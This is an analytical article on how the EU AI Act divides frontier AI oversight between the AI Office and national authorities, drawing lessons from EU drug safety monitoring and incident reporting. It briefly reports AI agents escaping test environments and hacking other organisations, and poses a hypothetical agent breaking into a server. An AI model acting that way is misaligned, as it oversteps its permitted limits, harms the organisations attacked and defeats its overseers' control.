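# Dividing frontier AI oversight between a central EU office and national authorities: lessons from drug safety monitoring

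## The two oversight systems and the question of who does what

The European Union supervises artificial intelligence at two levels under the 2024 AI Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. National regulators supervise most of the products that other companies build on those models. *Artificial Intelligence*, a case file from the regulatory news service MLex, calls this arrangement by its common name, a two-tier approach.

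The EU has monitored medicines in a similar way for much longer. A central agency and the member states' medicines regulators watch for side effects after patients start taking a drug. They have had decades to make and correct mistakes, and their record provides some guidance on how the newer system should divide its work.

Suppose an American company develops a model, and a software firm in Munich builds a hiring tool on it. Employers in Germany, Poland and Spain buy the tool, and it rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnic origin. Whom must the firm tell, who investigates, and who can stop the harm?

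Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply in full, the Munich firm will have to report to the regulator of each country where the harm occurred. Each of the three regulators must inform the Commission and can order the tool off its own national market. None can order the American company to withdraw the underlying model, because only the Commission has powers over models. If the American company had built the hiring tool itself, it would report to the AI Office, which would also investigate. With a medicine, reports from all three countries would go into one database, one committee could assess them together, and a single decision could bind every member state.

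The Commission's enforcement powers over AI models date only from 2 August 2026. Their first test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), began that October, when the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials were still assessing the replies as of 6 December.

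### Models, systems and the bodies of the AI Act

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. The consolidated text in law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has the current definitions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can integrate it into many products. An AI system is what people use, and it infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. ChatGPT, including its interface and filters, is a system built around a model.

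A company that develops a model or a system and markets it under its own name is its provider. A business or public body that uses a system in its work is a deployer. In the hiring example, the Munich firm is the system's provider, the American company is the model's provider, and the employers are deployers.

Some general-purpose models fall into a more strictly regulated class, those with systemic risk. The definition is slightly circular, because a systemic risk is one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The class therefore changes as the technology advances, and it corresponds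 roughly to what people in the field call frontier models.

The AI Office can demand documents from model providers, test their models and, where necessary, request that they restrict, withdraw or recall them. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the office's supervision to many of the systems that model developers build on their own models and to AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines, with exceptions that are important in practice.

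The national regulators under the Act are called market surveillance authorities. Every member state must have at least one, and several bodies in a country may share the role, so the AI Office does not necessarily have a single counterpart in each. By default, the authority that already checks machinery or toys also covers the AI in those products. Financial supervisors cover AI that banks use in their financial services, and data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, cover AI in policing. One authority per country acts as the single point of contact for the EU.

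Two further bodies give advice. The AI Board has one representative per member state, one of whom chairs it. The AI Office attends without a vote, provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda. The Board can issue opinions on its own initiative but cannot decide cases. The scientific panel consists of experts selected by the Commission, who must be independent of every AI provider. Its strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a concrete risk at EU level or may belong in the systemic-risk class. After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to investigate but is not obliged to. Member states can also call on the panel's experts for their own investigations and may have to pay a fee.

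Under the Act, a serious incident occurs when an AI system's malfunction leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The hiring tool would qualify on the fundamental rights ground.

### The medicines system

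Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of harm from medicines. In *Promoting and Protecting Public Health*, Santoro, Genov and colleagues (2017) give the fullest short account of how the EU does this. They worked at the central agency and at two national regulators, so they are well placed to describe how the parts fit together but less neutral about how well the system works.

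No company may sell a medicine in the EU without a marketing authorisation. For nearly all innovative medicines, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates the product and the Commission grants a single authorisation valid in every member state. Many older and generic products instead hold national authorisations from the medicines authority of each country where they are sold. Under either system, the company must file a risk management plan when it applies, report suspected side effects, and in most cases periodically reassess whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. If they no longer do, regulators can suspend or revoke the authorisation. AI developers face no close equivalent, because they don't need a licence to release a model in the EU.

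The EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) is at the centre of the safety work and meets every month. The member states appoint most of its members, and the Commission adds independent experts and representatives of patients and health professionals. One member, the rapporteur, leads each assessment, and the staff of a national authority do much of the work on behalf of all the other authorities.

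Reports of suspected side effects from across the EU go into EudraVigilance, a database that the EMA maintains. A signal is information from reports, trials or published studies that suggests a new or changed risk strongly enough to justify investigation. The EMA and the rapporteurs look for signals in centrally authorised medicines. National authorities do so for other medicines, and one member state may take the lead in monitoring a substance on behalf of the others. For the most serious concerns, a member state or the Commission can start a referral, which sends a medicine or class of medicines to the EMA for a single review and leads to one position for the whole EU.

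### From thalidomide to a European safety committee

Europe had no common law on medicines when thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Doctors gave the sedative to pregnant women for nausea, and around 10,000 children were born with severe malformations before the manufacturer withdrew it there in 1961. Many European countries responded by setting up licensing agencies, according to PharmTech's *Collaboration and Innovation in European Medicine Regulation*. In 1965 the member states' governments approved the first European law on medicines, which defined a medicinal product and made approval depend on evidence of quality, safety and efficacy. The governments wanted to protect public health, but they also feared that differing national controls would break up the young common market, a concern that also arose with the AI Act.

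Licensing stayed national for three more decades. A law of 22 July 1993 created a central agency, which opened in London on 26 January 1995, according to the Historical Archives of the European Union's *European Medicines Agency*. The agency formed a network with the national regulators rather than replacing them. The European Medicines Agency's *History of EMA* still credits the agency's success to cooperation within that network.

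In September 2004 the American company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx worldwide, after a trial found that long-term users had more heart attacks and strokes. Millions of people had already taken it. No regulator had ordered the withdrawal, which raised an awkward question about what safety monitoring was for. The Commission reviewed the European system over the following years. Santoro and colleagues cite an estimate for 2008 that adverse drug reactions accounted for 5% of hospital admissions in the EU and about 197,000 deaths a year. That estimate covers all medicines, including those that doctors used correctly and with known risks, so better monitoring could have prevented only some of those deaths.

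The EU passed its drug safety reform in 2010, and the new rules took effect in July 2012. Their main new institution was PRAC, a central committee for drug safety, which came 47 years after Europe's first medicines law. The medicines regulators built this central level on top of national agencies that already had staff, established practices and case files. For AI the order is closer to the reverse. The AI Act provided for both levels from the start, but the omnibus's preamble attributes part of the Act's troubles to delays in setting up the national level. The legislature enlarged the central level within two years of the Act's entry into force.

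### Who weighs the evidence and who decides

The AI Office and the EMA have different constitutional positions, though they may look similar. The EMA is a separate agency that gives scientific opinions. When PRAC finishes a safety review that includes a centrally authorised medicine, its recommendation goes to the EMA's main committee for human medicines, which adopts an opinion, and the Commission takes the legal decision. When the review covers only nationally authorised products, the recommendation goes to a coordination group of the member states. PRAC only advises, except that it can directly bind companies on the design and conduct of certain safety studies they must carry out after approval.

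There is no such handover for AI models. Article 3 of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission, and legally, any mention of the office in the Act means the Commission. The officials who test a model and those who decide on its recall work for the same institution.

This lets the Commission go from a worrying test result to an order without waiting for an outside committee's next meeting, and it makes clear who is responsible. But no independent body has to put a scientific verdict on record first. PRAC's recommendations are public, so if the Commission departed from one, doctors, companies and journalists could see it and ask why. The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, and the scientific panel can warn of risks, but the Commission does not need either body's consent.

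The rules on independence also differ between the two levels. The Act obliges national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but its article on the AI Office contains no equivalent sentence. The office does have some protection, because it is part of the Commission, which the EU treaties forbid to take instructions from governments or anyone else. But that rule does not separate AI supervision from the Commission's other work, which includes trade talks with the countries where most frontier developers are based and promoting the uptake of AI, an aim stated in the Act's first article. It is impossible to tell whether this will distort any decisions until there are decisions to examine.

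Member states also have less influence over frontier AI oversight than over drug safety monitoring. Their appointees on PRAC take part in the scientific judgement, and their own staff have often written the assessment. On the AI Board, the same governments can do little more than comment on how the Commission handles a frontier model.

### Why compare models with medicines

Others have made this comparison. In 2021 Peter Embi, a specialist in medical informatics, proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the adverse effects of algorithms in healthcare. In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in detail, describing AI versions of five drug safety practices: studies after approval, case reports, common data standards, tests of causation, and publication of known side effects. A later viewpoint article,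 *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, treats the term as established and includes complaints and the unintended exclusion of patients among the things a hospital should monitor. These writers focus mainly on methods and on medical AI, and they leave open how a central authority and national ones should divide the work.

The best reason to look to medicines for an answer is that in both fields some harms become visible only after release. Drug trials generally have no more than 3,000 participants, as Balendran and colleagues note. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 has about a 74% chance (0.9999 to the power of 3,000) of not appearing in a trial of that size. If a million people then take the drug, there will be around a hundred cases scattered over many countries, with perhaps three or four in a small one. A single doctor or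 small national regulator would see too few to recognise a pattern. Most testing before an AI model's release would likewise miss a failure that occurs once in a million requests, yet that failure would occur about a hundred times a day in a service that handles a hundred million requests daily. Regulators in both fields also oversee products they do not fully understand. Scientists still dispute how some widely used drugs, including paracetamol, work.

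Both products can also enter the whole EU market at once, a medicine through a central authorisation and a model when its developer offers it across the EU. One fault can therefore produce cases in 27 jurisdictions.

There is also a shortage of people who can judge the evidence. The AI Act requires every national authority to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. In the 2026 omnibus, the European Union's legislators called for the AI Office to have enough specialists of its own. All of these bodies are hiring from the same small pool, in competition with the companies they supervise. Medicines regulators deal with a similar shortage by letting all authorities rely on one authority's assessment.

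The comparison has some serious limits. A medicine's formula stays the same, but a provider can change an AI model overnight, so incident reports from March may concern a version that no longer exists in June. The same flexibility lets the provider fix a fault much faster than any drug company could. Balendran and colleagues add that an AI system's performance depends on factors such as the workflow and other software around it, as well as on the patient. Deliberate misuse is a harder problem, because pharmacovigilance relies on patients, doctors and companies who mostly want to report what went wrong, while a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network will try to prevent any report. Finally, a great many companies hold medicine authorisations, many of them with factories and offices in the EU, whereas frontier models come from a handful of firms based mostly in the United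 States and China. A national regulator may have no premises to inspect and little leverage over a company for which its country is a minor market. With so few developers, 27 national supervisors would also spend much of their time asking the same people the same questions. This argument for central supervision carries much less weight for medicines.

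## Which authority supervises which model, system or medicine

Which authority supervises a medicine depends on the kind of permission its maker obtained before selling it. AI companies need no such permission, so the AI Act assigns supervision mainly according to who built the model and the system, and whether the system is part of a very large online service. Both rules can place almost identical products under different authorities.

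### How a medicine gets its supervisor

A company can get a medicine authorised for the EU market by four routes. In the central route, the Commission grants a single authorisation. Companies must use this route for biotechnology medicines, gene and cell therapies, medicines for rare diseases, and new substances against cancer, HIV, diabetes and some other illnesses. They may use it for most other innovative medicines.

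The other routes end in national authorisations. Under the mutual recognition procedure, a company that already has an authorisation in one country asks others to accept it. Under the decentralised procedure, no country has authorised the medicine yet and the company applies to several at once. In both procedures, one country (the reference member state) writes the assessment and the others have 90 days to accept it. They can refuse only over a potential serious risk to public health. If another 60 days of talks don't resolve the disagreement, the EMA examines it and the Commission makes a decision that binds all the countries involved. The fourth route is a purely national authorisation, which covers a single country. Many older medicines have a separate authorisation in each country, because mutual recognition became compulsory only in 1998.

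The body that authorises a medicine also supervises it afterwards, although national authorities carry out the inspections even for centrally authorised medicines. Each company has a master file describing how it monitors safety, and the authority of the country where the file is kept checks that monitoring for the whole EU.

Medicines with the same active substance can fall under different authorities. The Commission authorised Viagra centrally in 1998. Makers of generic copies could later choose between central and national authorisation, so some versions of sildenafil, Viagra's active substance, are authorised centrally and many others nationally. A pharmacist in Madrid may stock two boxes of sildenafil, one authorised by the Commission and the other by the Spanish agency, although a newly discovered risk of the substance would concern both equally.

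The medicines system allows this split but limits its effects. A generic's product information has to follow the original's, and a referral can cover every product that contains a given substance, regardless of authorisation route.

### Where the AI Act draws the line

Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the chapter on providers of general-purpose AI models, and the Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office. A national authority can ask the Commission to use these powers.

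Systems are harder. The European Union's 2026 omnibus rewrote Article 75(1), which now gives the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups of them.

The first group consists of AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the same provider that developed the model. It also includes systems whose provider belongs to the same "undertaking" as the model's provider. This term from competition law means a single economic unit, however many companies it contains. A developer therefore cannot avoid supervision by the AI Office by putting its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another.

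The second group consists of systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. These categories come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's online safety law, and cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A system belongs to this group regardless of who developed its model, and even if it doesn't use a general-purpose model. For example, the group includes a system that only ranks videos on a very large platform.

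National authorities supervise most other systems, including everything that independent firms build on someone else's model. They also supervise most deployers, because the AI Office has exclusive competence over a deployer only if that deployer is also the system's provider or part of the same undertaking. When an insurer's staff use a chatbot at work, the AI Office supervises the chatbot's provider and a national authority supervises the insurer. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions.

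### The exceptions

The first group has four exceptions. The second has none, and this has become important since the Commission designated ChatGPT.

Regulated products are the first exception. An annex to the Act lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys, lifts, cars and aircraft. If a model developer puts its own model into a medical device, the national device authority remains responsible. The omnibus also moved machinery into the part of this annex that covers products to which hardly any of the Act applies directly. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. National machinery authorities will enforce them.

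National authorities also continue to supervise AI in critical infrastructure. This exception covers AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

A third exception covers systems for the administration of justice, such as a tool that helps judges research the law and apply it to facts. It does not cover systems intended to influence elections, although the Act puts them in the same entry in its list of high-risk uses. The AI Office would therefore supervise an election system built by a model developer.

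The exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions is badly drafted. It covers systems "provided by" these bodies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". But Article 74(6), in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, concerns only financial institutions. Police and border systems appear in Article 74(8). Read literally, the exception does not cover police and border authorities. The preamble suggests that it should, since it justifies the exceptions by the specialised supervision that already exists in some sectors. The Court of Justice may have to choose between the two readings.

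The words "provided by" probably matter more in practice. Even without the exception, a police force that builds a tool on somebody else's model is outside the AI Office's competence, because the model and the system have different providers. The exception mainly helps a force or a bank that develops its own general-purpose model, which few will do. If a frontier developer makes a facial recognition system and sells it to the police, the exception does not apply, because the police did not provide the system. The AI Office supervises the developer, and the national authority supervises only the police force as the system's user.

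### One model in four products

The American company's model from the hiring example could end up in four products: the company's own chatbot, the Munich firm's hiring tool, a credit scoring system developed by a bank, and a very large search engine in which another company uses the model to write answers. The Commission supervises the model in all four cases, but which authority supervises the system depends on the product.

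| Product | Supervisor of the system's provider | Supervisor of the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's chatbot | AI Office | National authority, for businesses that use it at work |
| The Munich firm's hiring tool | National market surveillance authorities | National authority of the employer's country |
| The bank's own credit scoring | National financial supervisor | The same, since the bank is both provider and deployer |
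| Answers in a very large search engine | AI Office | AI Office, if the search company is also the system's provider |

Microsoft's Bing is a real example of the last kind. The Commission designated it a very large search engine in 2023, the same year Microsoft added answers generated by OpenAI's models.

So far the national authorities have fairly little to enforce. The duties for hiring tools and credit scoring apply only from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a slide presentation to the member states, explains that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Until then, supervisors at both levels mainly enforce the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules.

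The bank's position is unusual because another central authority, the European Central Bank, directly supervises the financial soundness of the euro area's largest banks. The AI Act still gives oversight of their credit scoring systems to the national financial supervisor, which should pass on anything the central bank may need. A member state may also choose a different authority to oversee these systems. If the bank bought a finished scoring system from the American company instead of building one, the AI Office would supervise the seller and the national financial supervisor would supervise the bank.

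It is not always clear which authority should act. When the hiring tool rejects people because of their ethnic origin, the fault may lie in the model or in what the Munich firm added to it, and nobody can know which at first. National authorities can correct only the tool, and the AI Office can correct only the model. The authorities can exchange information and run joint investigations, with the AI Office coordinating, but no single body can decide about both.

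An employer might also paste job applications into the chatbot instead of using the hiring tool. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become its provider. The employer could then take on the same duties as the Munich firm, under a national authority, even though it built nothing. Article 75(2) requires national authorities to cooperate with the AI Office if they suspect that a general-purpose system that can be used for high-risk purposes breaks the rules. That paragraph dates from the original Act and does not fit easily with the exclusive competence that the omnibus added just above it, so the AI Office and the national authorities will have to work out who leads.

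A change of ownership can also change which authority supervises a system. If the American company bought the Munich firm, the AI Office would take over supervision of the hiring tool's provider from the national authorities when the deal closed, even though the software had not changed. A medicine stays on its authorisation route when one company sells it to another. There may be a good reason for the AI rule, since the merged company would control both the model and the tool, and one supervisor could examine both. But the national authority would lose a case it might have spent a year building, and the omnibus has no rules for handing over an open investigation.

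### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* puts ChatGPT's monthly EU users at about 159 million, three and a half times the threshold for designation.

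It was less obvious whether a chatbot is a search engine. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said ChatGPT resembles one because it can direct users to a website on request. The source added that the conclusion would have differed for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is. Under the AI Act, the AI Office supervises both kinds, Grok because it is part of a very large platform and ChatGPT because it now counts as a very large search engine.

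The AI Office was already responsible for ChatGPT because OpenAI develops both the model and the chatbot. ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine adds a second ground for the office's competence, one without exceptions. Suppose OpenAI added a legal research tool for judges to ChatGPT. Under the first ground alone, the exception for courts would leave the tool to a national authority. Because of the designation, the AI Office would supervise it instead. If a rival with 20 million EU users, too few for designation, launched the same tool in its own chatbot, the national authority would be responsible.

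The legislators probably did not intend this, since national authorities keep their knowledge of courts and medical devices however popular a chatbot becomes. But the wording favours the AI Office, and the preamble justifies the second ground separately, by the reach of these services and their potential for large and complex harm. The designation applies to the ChatGPT service, so it does not affect the Munich firm, and a hiring tool that uses one of OpenAI's models stays under national supervision.

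The DSA adds more supervisors. The Commission alone enforces the special duties of very large services. It shares enforcement of the general duties, such as those on illegal content, with the regulator of the country where the company has its EU base, which for OpenAI is Ireland. Data protection authorities keep their own powers over personal data. A single harmful answer from ChatGPT could therefore interest the AI Office, the Commission's DSA officials, the Irish online safety regulator and one or more data protection authorities. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that Brussels is still grappling with how its existing digital rules apply to AI services.

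Under the preamble to the omnibus, supervision of AI in very large services starts with the DSA, which obliges the company to assess and reduce its systemic risks and undergo audits. The DSA officials may ask the AI Office for its opinion. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, and each side should take account of fines the other has already imposed for the same conduct.

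Evidence is harder to share. According to the preamble, officials may use information obtained under either the DSA or the AI Act to enforce the other only if the company agrees, and Article 75a lets the AI Office use what it collects with its new powers over systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. If DSA officials found signs of a banned AI practice in OpenAI's confidential files, the AI Office might have to ask for the same documents again. This weakens one of the European Commission's arguments for centralising. In December 2025 its officials assured member states that cooperation with DSA enforcement was guaranteed because both teams belong to the Commission. That probably helps the teams share plans and expertise, but it helps less with evidence.

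Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the open questions to be answered only as the Commission's supervision proceeds. Three years earlier, they had explored ways to designate ChatGPT.

### How the omnibus moved the line

The original AI Act already gave the AI Office powers over systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. Those powers were not exclusive, so national authorities could in principle have acted against the same systems. The article on these powers did not mention very large platforms or search engines.

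On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to change both points. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would give the AI Office exclusive competence over the two groups of systems, except for regulated products. The Commission would define the office's exact enforcement powers later, in implementing acts.

The Commission gave coherence as its main reason. It already supervised the models and, under the DSA, the largest platforms, so it wanted to exercise all these powers together.

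The Commission also expected to save staff. It estimated that it would need 53 full-time posts for the new tasks, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing employees. Leaving supervision of these systems to the member states would take 117 posts across the EU, or just over four per country. Some saving is plausible with so few developers to supervise, but its size is uncertain because national authorities still need people who understand general-purpose models to supervise the products that other firms build on them. The Commission made the estimate itself and prepared no impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and offered no options worth comparing, even though they transfer power from national authorities to the Commission.

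Member states asked in December whether the AI Office would be independent enough. Officials replied that the office has the powers of a market surveillance authority but is not one, so the independence requirements for those authorities do not apply to it. They also said it did not need to become a separate agency. This may be legally correct, but it does not resolve the practical concern, which is greatest in fields such as policing and migration, where data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies supervise at national level. When a model developer itself builds a system for these fields, the AI Office now supervises the developer without having to meet the same conditions of independence.

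On 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion. They asked for clearer limits on the AI Office's competence and a firm role for data protection authorities, including in the planned EU sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. The final law involves data protection authorities in the sandboxes. The statement that the AI Office does not supervise the EU institutions' own systems appears only in its preamble, although an older article of the Act already makes the European Data Protection Supervisor responsible for those systems.

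Civil society groups mostly fought over other parts of the package. In November 2025, more than a hundred organisations had condemned the Commission's wider digital plans as a rollback of fundamental rights. Among other things, they objected that the AI changes would let companies exempt themselves from the high-risk rules without public notice, because the Commission had proposed to end registration for systems that fall within a high-risk area but that their providers consider harmless. The final law keeps a simpler form of registration, so authorities and the public can still see which companies have used the exemption. The groups had less success with the timetable. The delay to the high-risk duties affects national authorities most, because those duties make up much of what they are meant to enforce.

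The governments agreed their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 13 March 2026. They accepted exclusive competence but did not want the Commission to define its own powers later, so they wrote those powers and their limits into the law. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note of 17 April, explains that under the compromise text the AI Office "steps into the shoes" of a market surveillance authority.

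Lawmakers also added the exceptions for infrastructure, courts, police, borders and finance between the proposal and the final law. The one reason given in the preamble is that some sectors already have specialised supervisors. Other provisions of the Act suggest further reasons. When police or migration authorities provide a high-risk system themselves, its technical documentation must stay on their premises, and only staff with the right security clearance may see it. Governments have good reason to keep these files from an office in Brussels. Supervision must also not interfere with the independence of judges. The case for finance rests more on experience, because a bank's supervisor already knows its lending business and can check a scoring system as part of its existing supervision.

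By April, according to the Council of the EU, the two sides differed on only one point about the AI Office's powers over systems. The European Parliament wanted to remove the exclusivity of those powers so that national authorities could step in when the office took no enforcement action. This would have provided some protection if the office lacked staff or came under political pressure. It would also have been hard to tell when the office had failed to act. An investigation may look like inaction from outside for months, and authorities in several countries might lose patience at different times and issue conflicting orders.

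The Council's view prevailed in the regulation of 8 July 2026, which entered into force on 27 July. National authorities can ask the AI Office to act and are entitled to a reasoned answer, but they cannot act in its place. Under medicines law, by contrast, a member state can suspend the use of a centrally authorised medicine on its own territory in an emergency, until the EU reaches a final decision.

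## How incident reports reach the authorities

Patients, doctors and drug companies can all report a drug's suspected side effects, and their reports go into the same database. The AI Act relies mainly on the companies that develop AI models and systems to report incidents, and not all reports go to the same authority.

### From the patient to EudraVigilance

Suppose a man in Porto goes to hospital with liver damage two weeks after starting a new medicine. He or his doctor can report this to the company that sells the medicine or to the Portuguese medicines authority. They only need to suspect that the medicine caused the damage. The company or authority enters the case in a standard electronic form and sends it to the EU database EudraVigilance. If the company sent the report, the database automatically forwards it to the Portuguese authority, so the authority learns of the case even if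 nobody contacted it directly.

Companies and national authorities must report a serious reaction within 15 days of receiving the information, and a milder one within 90 days. A reaction is serious if it causes death, threatens life, requires a hospital stay, or leads to lasting disability or a birth defect. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) shows that companies sent about 80% of reports on time for the deadline they missed more often, and national authorities sent about 71% on time for theirs. In December 2025 the agency began sending every reporting organisation automatic notices about its punctuality.

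This route dates from 22 November 2017. Until then, companies generally sent reports of serious reactions in the EU to the authority of the country concerned, which passed them on, and countries differed in what else they required. The 2010 reform had already provided for direct central reporting, but it could not begin until a new version of EudraVigilance was ready. Since the switch, companies have also had to report non-serious reactions from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). National authorities now receive company reports through EudraVigilance, which forwarded 287,551 to them in 2025.

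EudraVigilance received 1,765,581 reports on authorised medicines that year. Companies sent 86% of them and national authorities sent the rest. About 64% concerned patients outside the European Economic Area, because companies must also report serious reactions that occur there. European regulators can therefore learn of a harm that first appears in Brazil or Japan before it appears in Europe. European patients and consumers were the original source of 113,300 reports, 11% fewer than in 2024.

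The number of reports is larger than the number of patients. The 641,898 reports from the European Economic Area concerned 463,567 individual cases, since a company or authority sends a follow-up when it learns more. The same case can also arrive twice, once through a doctor's report to the national authority and once through the company. The European Medicines Agency assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates in 2025. Companies have sometimes added to this work with the best of intentions, as Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* describes, by reworking existing reports and submitting them again. (An ICSR is an individual case safety report, the standard form for one patient.)

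Published case studies also used to produce duplicate reports, because every company selling a substance might report the same article. Since 2015 the agency has run a service that monitors the medical literature on the companies' behalf, and it has created more than 58,000 cases. AI authorities should expect duplicates too. If a fault in one model affects twenty products, twenty firms may report it without knowing about one another.

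### How much goes unreported

Most side effects never enter the database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) covers 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers looked for side effects intensively, for instance by following patients closely, and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

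Some of this underreporting does little harm, because the 94% includes many mild, well-known reactions, such as rashes, from which regulators would learn little. But serious reactions often went unreported too. In 19 studies that each looked at a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median underreporting rate was still 85%. In five hospital studies of more serious reactions, it was 95%.

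Reporting rates for severe reactions vary widely in later studies. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Over six years, the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. The review also mentions 80 patients who had a severe allergic reaction to a drug other than an antibiotic or similar medicine. Just under half of those cases had been reported.

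*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had found a strong link between under-reporting and what health professionals know and think about reporting. A busy doctor may not recognise a reaction, may be unsure of the cause, or may assume that somebody else has already reported it.

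Under-reporting strengthens the case for collecting reports centrally. In the earlier example, a side effect had a hundred cases across the EU, three or four of them in a small country. If people report only 6% of cases, the central database receives about six reports, while the small country has roughly an 80% chance of receiving none. National authorities working alone would therefore miss many harms that are visible at EU level, even if each did its job well.

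### What developers must report about their models

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The Act sets no deadline in days and does not specify when a report should also go to a national authority, or to which one.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets the number of days allowed for reporting an incident, which depends on the kind of harm. These deadlines largely match those that Article 73 of the Act sets for high-risk systems. The document is a chapter of the voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

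| Harm | Models, under the code | High-risk systems, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, affecting people in several member states | No separate deadline | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

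The developer's first report must cover, as far as it knows, when the incident happened, who was harmed, how events unfolded and what part the model played. The report must also describe the developer's response and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks. It sends a final report within 60 days of resolution, with a root cause analysis and any related near misses found in its monitoring. A developer may put several similar incidents into one report, so the AI Office should receive fewer of the duplicates that cause problems in EudraVigilance. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

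Under the code, developers should also look for incidents, including in police and media reports, social media and research papers. They should tell users and the firms that build on their models how to report incidents directly. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains the Commission's reasoning on record-keeping: the traces that lead up to an incident are scattered and may be overwritten before the company knows anything has gone wrong.

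The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act does not list such breaches among the harms that define a serious incident, and under the code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail. If an AI agent breaks into a server, reads some files and leaves, its developer could argue that the law requires no report, because nobody was hurt and no essential service stopped. The Commission could answer that the break-in seriously harmed property or, if the files contained personal data, that it breached obligations protecting fundamental rights. Neither argument is obviously right. For now, the clearest commitment to report such break-ins is in the code, which companies can decline to sign.

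### What providers of high-risk systems must report

The Munich firm with the hiring tool would follow Article 73 instead. It must report to the market surveillance authority of each member state where the incident occurred, as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines in the table are outer limits. They run from the day when the firm or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so the period may begin when an employer using the tool learns of the incident, even if the Munich firm has not. Under the code, the period begins only when the model's developer learns that its model was involved.

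The firm can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must investigate without delay, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in ways that could spoil the evidence. This rule matters more for software than for pills, since a repair can erase the fault that investigators need to see. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, even if it takes no action. When the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the national bodies that protect those rights.

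Under the AI Act, the provider of an AI medical device has to report only incidents involving fundamental rights, because medical device law already requires providers to report injuries and deaths. The same applies to certain other high-risk systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other laws.

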